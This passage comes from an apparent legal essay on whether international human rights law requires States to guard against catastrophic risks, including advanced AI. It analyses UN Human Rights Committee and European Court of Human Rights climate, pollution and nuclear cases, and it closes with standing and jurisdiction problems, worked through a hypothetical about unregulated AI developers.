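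Paraguay argued that the residents had not proved that pesticides had poisoned them. Prosecutors and the attorney general's office had asked for an autopsy four times, but nobody had carried one out, and the residents' blood and urine tests never reached the case file. The Committee held that complainants do not bear the whole burden of proof, especially when only the State has the necessary information. The Strasbourg Court later reasoned similarly when it refused to let Italy benefit from its failure to carry out studies in the Land of Fires.

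The Committee found that the spraying was a reasonably foreseeable threat to life and that the authorities had known about it for at least five years. It cited *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* as cases in which severe environmental degradation had violated the right to life. It concluded that Paraguay had violated Article 6 towards both the man who died and the relatives who survived. The Committee told Paraguay to investigate, punish those responsible, compensate the family and prevent similar violations.

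The survivors succeeded under the rule that a violation of the right to life does not require a death. The surviving asbestos workers in *Brincat* had failed, but the two groups are not quite comparable, because the Paraguayans had suffered acute poisoning. The rest of the case was also unusually clear, since the farms were breaking specific national rules, a national court had already blamed the State, and the danger had put people in hospital. The case does not settle whether a State violates the right to life when a threat is foreseeable but has not yet injured anyone.

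### Rising seas in Kiribati and the Torres Strait

Two climate complaints came closer to that situation. Ioane Teitiota, from the Pacific State of Kiribati, sought asylum in New Zealand, arguing that the rising sea was contaminating fresh water on his home island and leaving so little habitable land that people were fighting over it. New Zealand's courts rejected his claim, and in *Teitiota v. New Zealand* (2019) he complained that the country had put his life at risk by sending him back.

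The Committee ruled against him. According to Le Moli, it would overturn New Zealand's assessment only if that assessment was clearly arbitrary, a manifest error or a denial of justice, and he had not shown that it was. He himself estimated that Kiribati would become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, and the Committee thought this might leave time for Kiribati and other countries to protect its people. Duncan Laki Muhumuza, one of two dissenting members, compared the decision to forcing a drowning person back onto a sinking ship.

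Teitiota lost, but the Committee accepted that climate change could eventually make it unlawful to return people to a country threatened by rising seas. It reasoned that the risk of a whole country being submerged is so extreme that living conditions there might become incompatible with the right to life before the country disappeared. If a threatened disaster is severe enough, the violation can therefore occur before the disaster does. This reasoning applies to disasters that make life steadily worse as they approach, but some catastrophes would happen without that warning.

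In *Billy et al. v. Australia* (2022), eight Torres Strait Islanders brought a complaint against Australia to the UN Human Rights Committee. The sea was flooding their villages and burial grounds, and salt water had ruined their gardens. They wanted Australia to build sea walls and cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Australia replied that the harm had not yet happened. The Committee accepted the islanders as victims because the damage had already begun and they lived on small, low islands with few safe places to move to.

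The islanders won under Article 17 of the Covenant, which protects private life, family and home, and Article 27, which protects minority cultures. Their communities had been raising the problem since the 1990s, and Australia did not explain why it had taken so long to build the sea walls. Their Article 6 claim failed because the Committee found that they had not shown harm to their health or "a real and reasonably foreseeable risk" of physical danger or extreme hardship that could threaten their lives. As in *Teitiota*, it reasoned that the 10 to 15 years before the islanders expected their homes to become uninhabitable could give the State time to protect or relocate them, and some sea walls had already gone up.

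*Billy* is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that a government violates the right to life by failing to prevent a future catastrophe. It also does not establish that Australia had to cut its emissions. In its *Response of Australia to the Views of the Human Rights Committee* (2023), the Australian Government welcomed the absence of any finding on that subject, and its reading of the decision is correct.

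Five members dissented on Article 6. Three of them, Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin, argued that the majority had taken its standard from refugee cases such as *Teitiota*, when it should have asked, as in the Paraguayan case, whether there was "a reasonably foreseeable threat". They had a good point, because in *Teitiota* New Zealand was deciding whether to send a man to another country, whereas Australia was responsible for protecting the islands. The dissenters also objected that promises of sea walls could not make up for the loss of food and the damage to homes that had already occurred.

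Carlos Gómez Martínez dissented in the opposite direction. He did not see how the Committee could judge the sea walls inadequate under Articles 17 and 27 but be unable to do so under Article 6. The likely reason is that the delay had already damaged homes and culture, while the threat to life was mostly in the future, but the majority did not say this explicitly.

### The older nuclear complaints

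Before *General comment No. 36*, several people had asked the Committee to apply the right to life to nuclear hazards, but none obtained a ruling on whether a State had violated that right.

*E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982) concerned Port Hope, Ontario, where a federal corporation had dumped radioactive waste in the 1940s and 1950s. People had used material from the dumps to build houses. After large-scale pollution was discovered in 1975, Canada's nuclear regulator removed some of the waste, but about 200,000 tons remained near homes and a public swimming pool. The chair of a local environmental group complained on behalf of present and future generations, including 129 residents who had authorised her to act for them.

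The Committee accepted that she could represent the residents and thought that the complaint raised serious issues about the duty to protect life. But it declared the complaint inadmissible because she had not first tried the Canadian courts. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, she had argued that this would be pointless because radiation illness develops slowly, which would make an injury hard to prove, and because the waste would stay in the town during years of litigation. She also thought that nobody could sue in Canada on behalf of future generations.

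In *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996), residents of French Polynesia challenged France's decision to resume underground nuclear tests at the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. They argued that the explosions would crack the atolls, release radiation and increase the likelihood of a catastrophic accident. The Committee said that this last claim was highly controversial even among scientists and that it could not determine whether the claim was correct. It found that the residents had not shown that the tests violated their right to life or posed a real threat of doing so, and it declared their complaint inadmissible.

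The Committee found that the people living nearest to the tests could not complain about the danger. It nevertheless ended its decision by repeating its 1984 statement that nuclear weapons testing was among the greatest threats to the right to life.

A complaint by more than two thousand Dutch citizens failed for a similar reason in *Aalbersberg and Others v. the Netherlands* (2006). They objected to the Dutch government's position that using nuclear weapons could be lawful. The Committee held that they had not shown that this position had violated, or was about to violate, the right to life of each of them. So even when a general comment describes a threat to everyone, the Committee may refuse to examine an individual's complaint about it.

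### "Reasonably foreseeable" and "real and immediate"

The Committee cites the Strasbourg Court's *Osman* judgment in a footnote on due diligence, but did not adopt that test's words "real and immediate". The two tests set a similar standard for what governments should know, because a threat that a State should reasonably have foreseen is much the same as one it "ought to have known" about. They differ on timing. A disaster can be foreseeable thirty years in advance, whereas even the most generous Strasbourg judgments require some kind of immediacy before the operational duty applies.

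In the earlier laboratory example, the specialists' estimate of 0.1 per cent makes an escape foreseeable in the ordinary sense. A State could still argue that the chance is too small, or the estimate too speculative, for the escape to be "reasonably" foreseeable, and neither the Committee nor the Court has set a minimum probability. But the State could not defend itself under paragraph 18 merely by pointing out that no escape was imminent.

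When deciding complaints, however, the Committee requires some of the immediacy that the Comment omits. People must show that a State has already impaired their rights or is about to do so, and that their risk is "more than a theoretical possibility". In *Billy* the majority also required the risk to life to be "real", and treated a period of 10 to 15 years as a reason to find no violation. A cautious Strasbourg judge might have reached a similar result.

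That reasoning depends on the State using the time it has. The Committee relied on the sea walls Australia was building. If Australia had done nothing and had no plan, the same 10 to 15 years would have been a much weaker excuse. The reasoning also holds only if the State can still act once the danger is closer, which is true of a slow flood but not necessarily of a virus or a reactor accident.

### Objections to the Comment, and reasons to follow it

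During the drafting of the Comment, the United States, Australia and Denmark questioned whether the Committee was creating new legal obligations. According to Le Moli, Shany answered that the Comment would only set out how the Committee expected States to carry out their existing obligations. That answer does not fully meet the objection, because the dispute is over what those obligations are. The United States has also long maintained that the Committee's interpretations do not bind States.

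Canada doubted whether Article 6 protects a "life with dignity" as well as physical survival, but Shany insisted on keeping the idea. Australia argued in *Billy* that the rules of treaty interpretation did not support it and that a separate treaty covers social and economic rights. The Committee answered that the Covenant's preamble refers to human dignity and to freedom from "fear and want".

The objection to the Comment's breadth is strongest against paragraph 26. If homelessness, drug use and road accidents all fall under the right to life, almost any failure of social policy could become a violation, and governments that ratified the Covenant could fairly say that they had not agreed to this. The objection is weaker against paragraphs 18 and 21, because the Covenant itself requires States to "ensure" the right to life and to protect it by law, and courts in Europe and the Americas had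 already applied similar duties to dangers created by private actors. A claimant concerned about mass death from a badly regulated technology does not need to rely on the idea of a dignified life.

The best authority for taking the Comment seriously is a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. In *Diallo* (2010), a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court said it should "ascribe great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant because States had created the Committee specifically to supervise the treaty. It also cited consistency and legal certainty. The Court added that it was not obliged to follow the Committee, and in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021) it departed from the interpretation of another UN treaty body, which monitors racial discrimination.

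States that said nothing about the Comment have not necessarily accepted it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that silence should not be presumed to show agreement with a treaty body's interpretation. Several governments also objected to the Comment, which makes it even harder to claim that all parties to the Covenant share the Committee's view. The Comment is therefore most persuasive where the words of the Covenant or decided cases support it, and paragraph 18 has support from both. The statement in paragraph 7 that a threat alone can violate the right to life has less support, since in *Portillo Cáceres* the threat had already injured people.

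The Committee also has few ways to apply the Comment to some of the States that matter most for advanced AI. The United States and the United Kingdom are parties to the Covenant but have not accepted the Optional Protocol, so the Committee cannot decide an individual's complaint that either government has failed to protect their life. It can still question both governments about dangerous industries when it reviews the reports that every party must submit, and it can publish recommendations. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

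## Who can complain of a risk that everyone bears

A government can fail in its duty to protect life without anyone being entitled to take it to court. Only those who claim to be victims of a violation can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, and a danger that threatens a whole population in the same way gives nobody a special claim. The leading judgment on this problem, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), concerned climate change. The Grand Chamber declared four older women's complaints about Swiss climate policy inadmissible, but ruled in favour of an association of older women.

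### Victims and the public interest

The victim requirement in Article 34 of the Convention, which lawyers call victim status, excludes an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings in the public interest about a law or policy that has not directly affected them. The Court recognises three kinds of victim:

- A direct victim is someone whom the violation has personally affected, such as a resident who nearly drowned in the Vladivostok flood.
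- An indirect victim is usually a close relative of a direct victim, as Vladimir Budayev's widow was after the Tyrnauz mudslide.
- A potential victim is someone who belongs to a group that a law puts at risk, or whom a violation may affect in the future.

People who fear a future violation must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that it is likely to affect them personally, and the Court accepts such complaints only in highly exceptional circumstances. Judge Eicke, who dissented in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, listed the main examples of people whom the Court has excused from showing that a measure has already affected them: people facing deportation to a country where they may suffer inhuman treatment, people who must change their behaviour or risk prosecution, and people whom the authorities may have put under secret surveillance. In all these examples the State itself threatens the applicant,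 and none concerns a failure to control a dangerous industry.

Applicants who feared an industrial or technological hazard have had little success. In *Asselbourg and Others v. Luxembourg* (1999), the applicants complained about a factory that made steel from scrap iron. The Court held that it was not enough to mention the pollution risks of such a process. The applicants had to show that inadequate precautions by the authorities had made damage so probable that the situation already amounted to a violation. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, had rejected a complaint about French nuclear tests in Polynesia on similar reasoning, even though the applicants had submitted a series of scientific reports.

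### Why a danger to everyone singles out no one

An engineered virus would threaten everyone in a country alike, so nobody could claim the special connection to the rubbish tip that the residents of Ümraniye had. In some other fields, the Court accepts complaints from any member of a class of people with a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation. It refused to apply that rule to climate change because the class would include almost everyone.

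In the ordinary sense of the word, a person can be a "victim" however many others are too. If someone is about to poison the reservoir of a city of a million people, each resident is in as much danger as if they lived there alone. The Court restricts who counts as a victim out of concern for the role of judges. It reasoned that if too many people could sue over general policy, they would use the courts to obtain changes that parliaments and governments should decide. But it also recognized that restricting access too tightly could let "even obvious deficiencies" in government violate people's rights without any court being able to hear the case.

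### Complaints before anyone has died

Survivors of a disaster can complain much more easily than people who fear one. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), a road accident case, the Court said that a survivor can rely on Article 2 if the activity by its nature put their life at real and imminent risk and their injuries seemed life-threatening when they occurred. If the activity was dangerous enough, the survivor may not need to have been injured, as in the Vladivostok flood case. The Court made clear in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that its special rules for climate cases do not affect complaints about a specific loss already suffered.

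People exposed to a hazard that has not yet caused harm find it harder to bring a complaint, because the Court states that, in theory, it can examine a violation only after it has occurred. But a failure to regulate may itself be the violation. A resident of Ümraniye who had applied to Strasbourg in 1992 with the experts' report would have had a strong argument that the violation had already begun.

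### The women and their association

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 women whose average age is 73. The association and four individual women argued that Switzerland was doing too little to cut its greenhouse gas emissions and that this put older women at particular risk from heatwaves. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had found that older adults were among those most likely to fall ill or die from heat. The Swiss courts refused to examine the merits of the case.

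The Strasbourg Court decided that it could not simply apply its case law on pollution, because carbon dioxide comes from countless sources, is not poisonous at ordinary concentrations and harms people only through a long chain of events. It therefore devised a separate test, with a threshold it called "especially high", for individuals who complain about climate policy. They must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection, because the State has not taken adequate measures to reduce the harm.

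All seventeen judges agreed that the four women did not meet it. Belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. Three of the women had submitted medical records and described their difficulties in hot weather, but the Court found no critical medical condition that neither public measures nor reasonable personal precautions could relieve. The fourth had asthma but said she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

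The association had to meet different conditions. It had to be lawfully established in Switzerland or entitled to act there, have the defence of human rights among its purposes, and be genuinely qualified to represent people threatened by climate change. It did not have to show that any of its members would have qualified as a victim. The Court accepted by sixteen votes to one that the association met these conditions.

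A group can complain even when no individual in it can. The Court explained that climate litigation is expensive and complex, and that associations may be the only realistic way for some people to defend their interests. It also mentioned future generations, who will bear much of the harm but cannot take part in today's decisions. By admitting associations that meet its conditions, the Court could review Swiss policy without allowing every resident of Switzerland to sue.

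### A real prospect of a different outcome

Switzerland argued that its share of global emissions was too small to make much difference. The Court replied that each State is responsible for its own share and cannot avoid that responsibility by pointing to other States. It added that applicants do not have to prove that the harm would not have occurred but for the State's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

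Suppose an inspection would have had a one-in-three chance of finding the fault that later caused a factory to explode. A court that asked whether an inspection would probably have prevented the explosion would have to say no. A one-in-three chance could still be a "real prospect", although the European Court of Human Rights has never put a figure on that phrase.

The Court took this approach from earlier judgments on subjects other than climate change, such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), which concerned sexual abuse in a school. A claimant in an AI case could therefore rely on it if the government argued that a determined company would have evaded the rules or that developers in other countries would have caused the disaster anyway. The claimant would still have to prove a sufficiently serious risk and show how the government's failure had increased it.

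### Less discretion over aims than over means

The Court then set different margins of appreciation for aims and means. States have limited discretion over whether to commit to fighting climate change and what targets to set, because the threat is grave and they have already agreed to reach carbon neutrality. They have wide discretion over the means, such as taxing petrol or subsidising trains.

The Court set out five things that it would look for:

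- a date for reaching carbon neutrality, with a carbon budget (the total amount the country may still emit) or an equivalent calculation
- intermediate targets
- evidence that the State is meeting those targets
- regular updates based on the best available evidence
- timely and consistent action

Missing one of these does not necessarily put a State in breach, since the Court makes an overall assessment. Switzerland had several gaps. In 2009 its government found that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent between 1990 and 2020, but Swiss law required only 20 per cent and the country achieved about 11. Voters rejected a new law in 2021. A temporary replacement set targets only until 2024, and Switzerland had no carbon budget or equivalent. The Court found a violation by sixteen votes to one.

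A claimant in an AI case could use the same distinction to argue that a government may choose between licences, inspections and strict liability but may not decide that preventing mass death is unnecessary. However, States have agreed on a temperature goal and have no equivalent figure for the risk from AI, so judges would have less reason to narrow a government's discretion over its aims.

### Why the violation was of Article 8

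The Court found a violation of Article 8, the right to private and family life, but did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life under Article 2. It accepted that Article 2 could apply to inadequate climate policy if the risk to life was real and imminent, and said that courts assessing this should bear in mind that the effects of climate change may be irreversible. But it thought it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had life-threatening consequences, and held unanimously that it did not need to decide the Article 2 complaint.

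*KlimaSeniorinnen* is therefore no authority for the claim that a State violates the right to life by failing to prevent a future catastrophe. This may matter little to claimants in practice, because the Court said that its principles under Articles 2 and 8 are very largely the same, and the new right it derived from Article 8 covers serious effects of climate change on people's lives as well as their health. A lawyer bringing a complaint about a catastrophic risk would do well to rely on both articles.

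### Judge Eicke's dissent

Judge Eicke agreed that climate change was urgent but thought that the majority had gone beyond interpreting the Convention and created a new right. European governments had repeatedly declined to add a right to a healthy environment to the treaty. He also argued that Article 34 allows an association to apply only if it claims to be a victim itself, and that the majority had in effect allowed the *actio popularis* it said it excluded.

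He doubted that the Court could handle the work it had taken on. A team of 21 experts had reviewed an earlier Swiss emissions submission, and Switzerland's latest climate report ran to 297 pages. If national law did not let associations sue, the Strasbourg judges might have to examine such evidence without findings from a national court. He also feared that litigation would distract governments from acting quickly. He would have found a violation only of Article 6, because the Swiss courts had refused to hear the case. All the judges agreed that Article 6 had been violated.

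Eicke's most interesting argument was that the majority had not shown that an exception for associations was needed. He accepted that the Court could relax its rules on victims if important rights would otherwise go unprotected. But the majority had rejected the four women's claims for lack of evidence, which implied that someone with better evidence could succeed. The argument is a fair criticism of the majority's reasoning. It is less convincing as a reason to turn the association away, because Eicke himself thought that no individual was likely ever to satisfy the traditional test in a case about cutting emissions.

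Later cases have supported that prediction. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) reports that no individual applicant in the climate cases the Court had decided by then had qualified as a victim under the new test. In *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), the Court again relied on the applicants' ability to adapt to the heat. One critic thought this approach might shift the burden from the State to the individual.

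*Müllner v. Austria* may offer individuals their best chance of complaining about a risk that everyone bears. Mr Müllner has a form of multiple sclerosis that gets worse in the heat. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) explains that above 25 degrees he cannot move independently and needs an electric wheelchair. He applied in March 2021, and although the Court gave his case priority, it had not ruled by June 2026. Even a win would help people whose bodies make them unusually vulnerable, and few dangers from AI would depend on a person's body in that way.

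### Oil licences in the Barents Sea

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) concerned what a State must find out before it allows a dangerous activity. In 2016 Norway issued ten petroleum licences in the Barents Sea. Six young people and two organisations complained that Norway had not properly assessed the effects on the climate.

The Court rejected the individual applicants' complaints because the applicants did not qualify as victims. One of them had described episodes of depression and climate anxiety that sometimes kept her away from school. The Court noted that the applicants had submitted no medical certificates, and *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) lists climate anxiety among the claims that failed. Both organisations could complain, even though Greenpeace Nordic has supporters and donors instead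 of members. An association without members can therefore complain if it shows in another way that it represents the people affected.

On the merits, the Court held that before a State authorises a potentially dangerous activity that might harm people through climate change, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment in good faith, using the best available science. For a petroleum project, the assessment must include the emissions from burning the fuel, even if it is burned abroad. The State must also consult the public while all options are still open.

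Norway had put off part of this work, but the Court found no violation because the authorities could still complete it before approving production. The judgment became final on 28 January 2026.

The judgment does not establish a duty to study advanced AI projects before approving them, because the Court tied the duty to climate change and Article 8. Such a rule would suit AI well, but it would be hard to apply without a licensing system. Norway had one, so it had to prepare an assessment before making its decision. A government that lets companies build and sell AI systems without permission never makes such a decision. A claimant would first have to argue that the State should have required permission, and *Öneryıldız* is the better precedent for that.

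### A request to ban a product

The nearest precedent for a demand to ban AI systems is the European Court of Human Rights case *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025). In May 2021 three people and the environmental association Global 2000 asked Austria's economics minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels. The ban would start with solid fuels such as coal in 2025 and extend in stages to aviation fuel in 2040. Failing that, they asked for equally effective measures. They relied on a section of the Trade Act that lets the minister protect life and health from dangerous products.

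The minister refused, saying that the Act covered ordinary trade hazards and gave her no power to move the country away from fossil fuels. The Austrian courts agreed. The Constitutional Court accepted that a State may not leave people entirely without adequate protection, but held that nobody has a right to a particular measure.

In a decision of 18 November 2025, which it notified to the parties on 11 December, the Strasbourg Court unanimously declared the application inadmissible. It doubted that Article 2 applied and considered the climate complaints under Article 8 alone. None of the individuals qualified as a victim:

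- Peter Fliegenschnee, born in 1940, said that he had heart disease and had suffered a heart attack, but submitted no medical evidence.
- A 28-year-old woman relied on the many years of warming ahead of her, which was not enough.
- A farmer who feared for her crops had not identified any particular vulnerability.

The Court did not decide whether Global 2000 could represent other people, because its complaint failed anyway. Article 8 does not guarantee "a particular mitigation measure by a specific State body" under a law of the applicant's choice. This was even clearer here because the Austrian minister had no power to impose the ban.

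The association had also offered little evidence that Austria's policy as a whole was inadequate. It cited a report in which the national environment agency predicted that existing measures would cut the relevant emissions by 27 per cent by 2030, although European Union law required a cut of 48 per cent. The Court accepted the agency's finding but said that it could not assess the whole policy on that basis alone. The Court gave particular weight to the fact that the association had not described trying any other legal remedy or claimed that none existed.

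Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) argues that the Court neither raised its requirements nor retreated from *KlimaSeniorinnen*. That seems right, since the Court did not hold that a State could never breach the Convention by allowing the sale of a dangerous product. In *Öneryıldız*, the lack of a gas-extraction system counted against Türkiye, although nobody had to prove a right to that particular system.

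A group that asked a trade minister to ban advanced AI models would probably lose for the same reasons as Global 2000. It would do better to complain that the State had no adequate system for controlling them and to name a ban as one possible remedy. If there were no rules at all, the State could not rely on its discretion to choose between means of protection, because it would not have chosen any.

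### Urgenda and the national courts

National courts can sometimes give claimants more than the Strasbourg court can. The best example is *Urgenda v. the Netherlands*, in which the Dutch environmental foundation Urgenda sued the State on behalf of the public and almost 900 citizens. A court in The Hague ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that order on 20 December 2019.

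The Dutch Supreme Court relied on Article 2 as well as Article 8, unlike the Strasbourg judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. It held that a risk is "immediate" under Article 2 if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm may come only in the longer term. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. The government remained free to decide how to make the required emissions cuts.

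Urgenda did not have to qualify as a victim, because Dutch law allows foundations to sue to protect the interests of a large group and the Supreme Court held that Article 34 governs only access to Strasbourg. The Convention sets minimum standards, so every State may allow more claimants into its own courts. But Urgenda also had an advantage that an AI claimant would lack, which was broad international agreement that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent. The judges could therefore adopt the bottom of that range without inventing a target.

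Other legal systems are less favourable. The United Kingdom's Human Rights Act 1998 adopts the Strasbourg definition of a victim and does not let judges treat a failure to propose legislation as unlawful. A British association that wanted a law on advanced AI would therefore struggle to bring an *Urgenda* case under the Act.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court found that the Swiss courts had violated the association's right of access to a court. That right covers disputes about how a government applies existing law, but it does not entitle anyone to have a court make parliament pass a new law. It would therefore help little in a country with no AI law to apply.

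### What the Court can order

A Strasbourg judgment mainly declares that a State has violated the Convention. The Court can also award compensation and costs, and it sometimes indicates what the State should do next. It cannot repeal a law, take a product off the market or close a company. It can ask a State to take interim measures, most often to halt a deportation, but only when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. Such a risk would be difficult to prove when the timing of the danger is uncertain.

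In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court awarded the association 80,000 euros for its costs and declined to prescribe any measures because the subject was so complex. It left Switzerland to choose them under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers. In *Cannavacciuolo* it used a pilot judgment to give Italy detailed instructions and a deadline. The Court could take either approach in an AI case, though it would probably be more cautious about a new technology than about buried waste.

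Switzerland's response shows that winning a case can have limited effect. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* records that the Swiss government criticised the judgment in August 2024, said that it already met the requirements for climate policy and opposed letting more associations sue. Supervision of the case continued. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the supervisors later noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions using a method it chose. They invited it to consider setting up an independent body to monitor its climate policy and planned to return to the case in 2026.

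### Three claimants and an AI industry

Suppose three companies in a country called Corland build very powerful AI systems. No law requires them to obtain a licence, test their systems or report accidents. The government's scientific advisers have warned that such a system could one day cause mass death. Last winter one company's system, which was running a chemical warehouse, opened the wrong valve and released gas that killed eleven people. Three claimants have failed in the national courts and now apply to Strasbourg.

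Ines is a teacher who fears that a future AI system will kill her and everyone she knows. If the Court applied the climate test to her, she would have a strong case on one part of it, because neither she nor the State could adapt to such a disaster as they can to heat, by staying indoors or installing air conditioning. But she also has to show an unusually high level of exposure, and she is no more exposed than anyone else in Corland, so she would almost certainly lose even if the advisers are right.

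Safe Horizon is an association with 4,000 members that campaigns for AI regulation. It would probably lose too, because in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court limited the special rule for associations to climate change. If the Court extended that rule to AI, Safe Horizon would need to show that it defends people's human rights and genuinely represents those at risk. It should submit its statutes and details of its supporters, which Global 2000 did not do, and explain why Corland's existing laws are inadequate.

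Tomas's sister died at the warehouse, so he can complain about her death as an indirect victim. He can argue that compulsory testing would have had a real prospect of preventing the accident, and can also complain if nobody investigated it properly. His claim resembles the industrial accident cases, and he has by far the best chance of winning.

But a victory for Tomas might do little about the danger that worries Ines. The Court would examine Corland's lack of rules only so far as it affected his sister. The government could then regulate AI in chemical warehouses and leave the companies free to build more powerful systems. Tomas would achieve more if he could show that his sister died because Corland required no safety testing of any AI system, since correcting that failure could also reduce the larger risk. Safe Horizon could help him by paying for lawyers and asking the Court to let it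 submit its own evidence.

### Extending the climate rule on associations

Most of the Court's practical reasons for admitting associations in climate cases apply to other dangers that threaten everyone. The evidence is technical and expensive, the harm may be irreversible, and the people with the most to lose may be too young to vote or not yet born. Judge Krenc's criticism in *Cannavacciuolo* supports extending the rule at least to other environmental harm.

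The argument is stronger for a sudden catastrophe than for climate change. As the planet warms, someone like Mr Müllner may become ill enough to qualify as a victim while there is still time to act. If a disaster came without warning and killed most of the population, nobody could qualify until it was too late. A court that waited for a victim would offer no protection against the worst outcomes.

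An extension faces serious objections. The Court relied on treaties in which States had promised to limit climate change, and on the Aarhus Convention, which gives environmental associations a recognised role in legal proceedings. No government in the case disputed the IPCC's findings. Without comparable agreement about another danger, judges would have to decide between rival experts, often with no findings from a national court. Associations could also form around every feared catastrophe, even very unlikely ones, and the Court already has more applications than it can decide quickly.

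These objections are better arguments for strict conditions than for a complete bar. The Court could admit an association only if official or widely accepted scientific assessments identified a grave and irreversible danger and no individual could realistically qualify in time. That would exclude most speculative complaints. It would also follow Judge Eicke's principle that an exception is justified when important rights would otherwise go unprotected, although he might not agree with this use of it. The Grand Chamber could adopt such a rule without overruling itself, because a smaller panel of seven judges decided *Cannavacciuolo*.

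## Which State owes the duty when the danger crosses borders

Ines, Tomas and the members of Safe Horizon all live in Corland, where the companies build their systems, but most of the people who would die in a worldwide AI disaster live elsewhere. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters in the United States or China, neither of which is a party to the Convention. A person in Lisbon or Nairobi who fears what these companies are building must either find a State that owes a duty to people outside its borders or ask their own government to protect them from a foreign company.

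### Which treaties bind which States

The Convention binds the 46 member States of the Council of Europe. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022. The Covenant had 175 parties on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). Fewer States let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol to the International Convenant on Civil and Political Rights* listed 116 in July 2026.

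| State | Convention | Covenant | Individual complaints to the Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | Signed only | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |
| France, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | No |

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 with several conditions. Its reservation to Article 6 preserves its right to execute convicted criminals and does not affect the duty to protect people from private dangers. A separate declaration that the Covenant's main articles are "not self-executing" matters more here. It means that a claimant cannot rely on those articles directly in an American court unless Congress has passed a law to implement them.

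China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. As a signatory, China must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this is a far weaker obligation than a duty to regulate an industry. China is also one of the 196 parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which recognises every child's inherent right to life and which every UN member except the United States has joined. Customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all States, also protects human rights. China therefore has obligations towards human life, but people in other countries cannot take it to an international court for breaking them.

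### Duarte Agostinho and control over people

Article 1 of the Convention obliges States to secure its rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", which usually means everyone in their territory. The European Court of Human Rights has recognised some exceptions, mainly where a State controls an area abroad, as an occupying army does, or where its agents have authority over a person, as when soldiers detain someone. The Court examines how a State treated people only if they were within its jurisdiction, and a finding of jurisdiction does not mean that the State is responsible for violating their rights.

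The Court applies these exceptions narrowly. In October 2025 it rejected 21 Iraqis' complaints of ill-treatment linked to a 2004 search and arrest operation near Basra. It held that the applicants had not been within Denmark's jurisdiction, even though Danish soldiers had taken part at the request of the Iraqi authorities (Council of Europe, *Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights*, 2026).

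The leading decision on dangers that cross borders is the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people from Portugal complained about the heatwaves and wildfires that climate change was bringing there. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* explains that they relied on the right to life, the ban on inhuman treatment, the right to private and family life and the ban on discrimination. They argued that suing Portugal alone would achieve little because most of the emissions came from elsewhere.

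The European Court of Human Rights (2024) accepted much of the applicants' factual case. It agreed that States have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that those emissions affect people abroad who have no say in those States' democratic processes, and that climate change is a problem of a "truly existential nature" for humankind. But it held that none of this gave the other States jurisdiction over the applicants.

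The applicants had proposed that a State should have jurisdiction if it controls people's "Convention interests", such as their lives and health. The Court replied that a State must control the person, with an exception for its case law on intentional killings by State agents. A government that sends an agent to shoot someone abroad may therefore have to answer for the death, but it does not have to answer to foreign victims of a factory it regulates carelessly. The judges feared that the applicants' test would have no limit, since almost anyone in the world could bring a claim against any party to the Convention, which would become "a global climate-change treaty".

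Portugal did have jurisdiction over the applicants, because they lived there. But they had not first taken their case to the Portuguese courts, where anyone can sue to protect the environment without showing a direct interest. The complaint against Portugal therefore failed too, and the Court never considered whether any State had done enough.

The decision has an odd result for AI. A Londoner who met the test for victim status could complain to Strasbourg that the United Kingdom had failed to regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but a person in Lisbon who faced the same danger could not. Armando Rocha, writing for Verfassungsblog, calls the outcome dismaying at first glance but predictable from the Court's earlier judgments.

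A claimant could try to distinguish AI from climate change. The Court noted that greenhouse gases come from basic activities such as farming, heating and transport, not just from particular dangerous installations. The most capable AI systems, however, are built by a few companies and trained in data centres that a government can locate. This difference answers part of the Court's reasoning, but it does not satisfy the requirement of control over the person. The concern about unlimited claims would also be greater, because a single company's system might endanger everyone on Earth.

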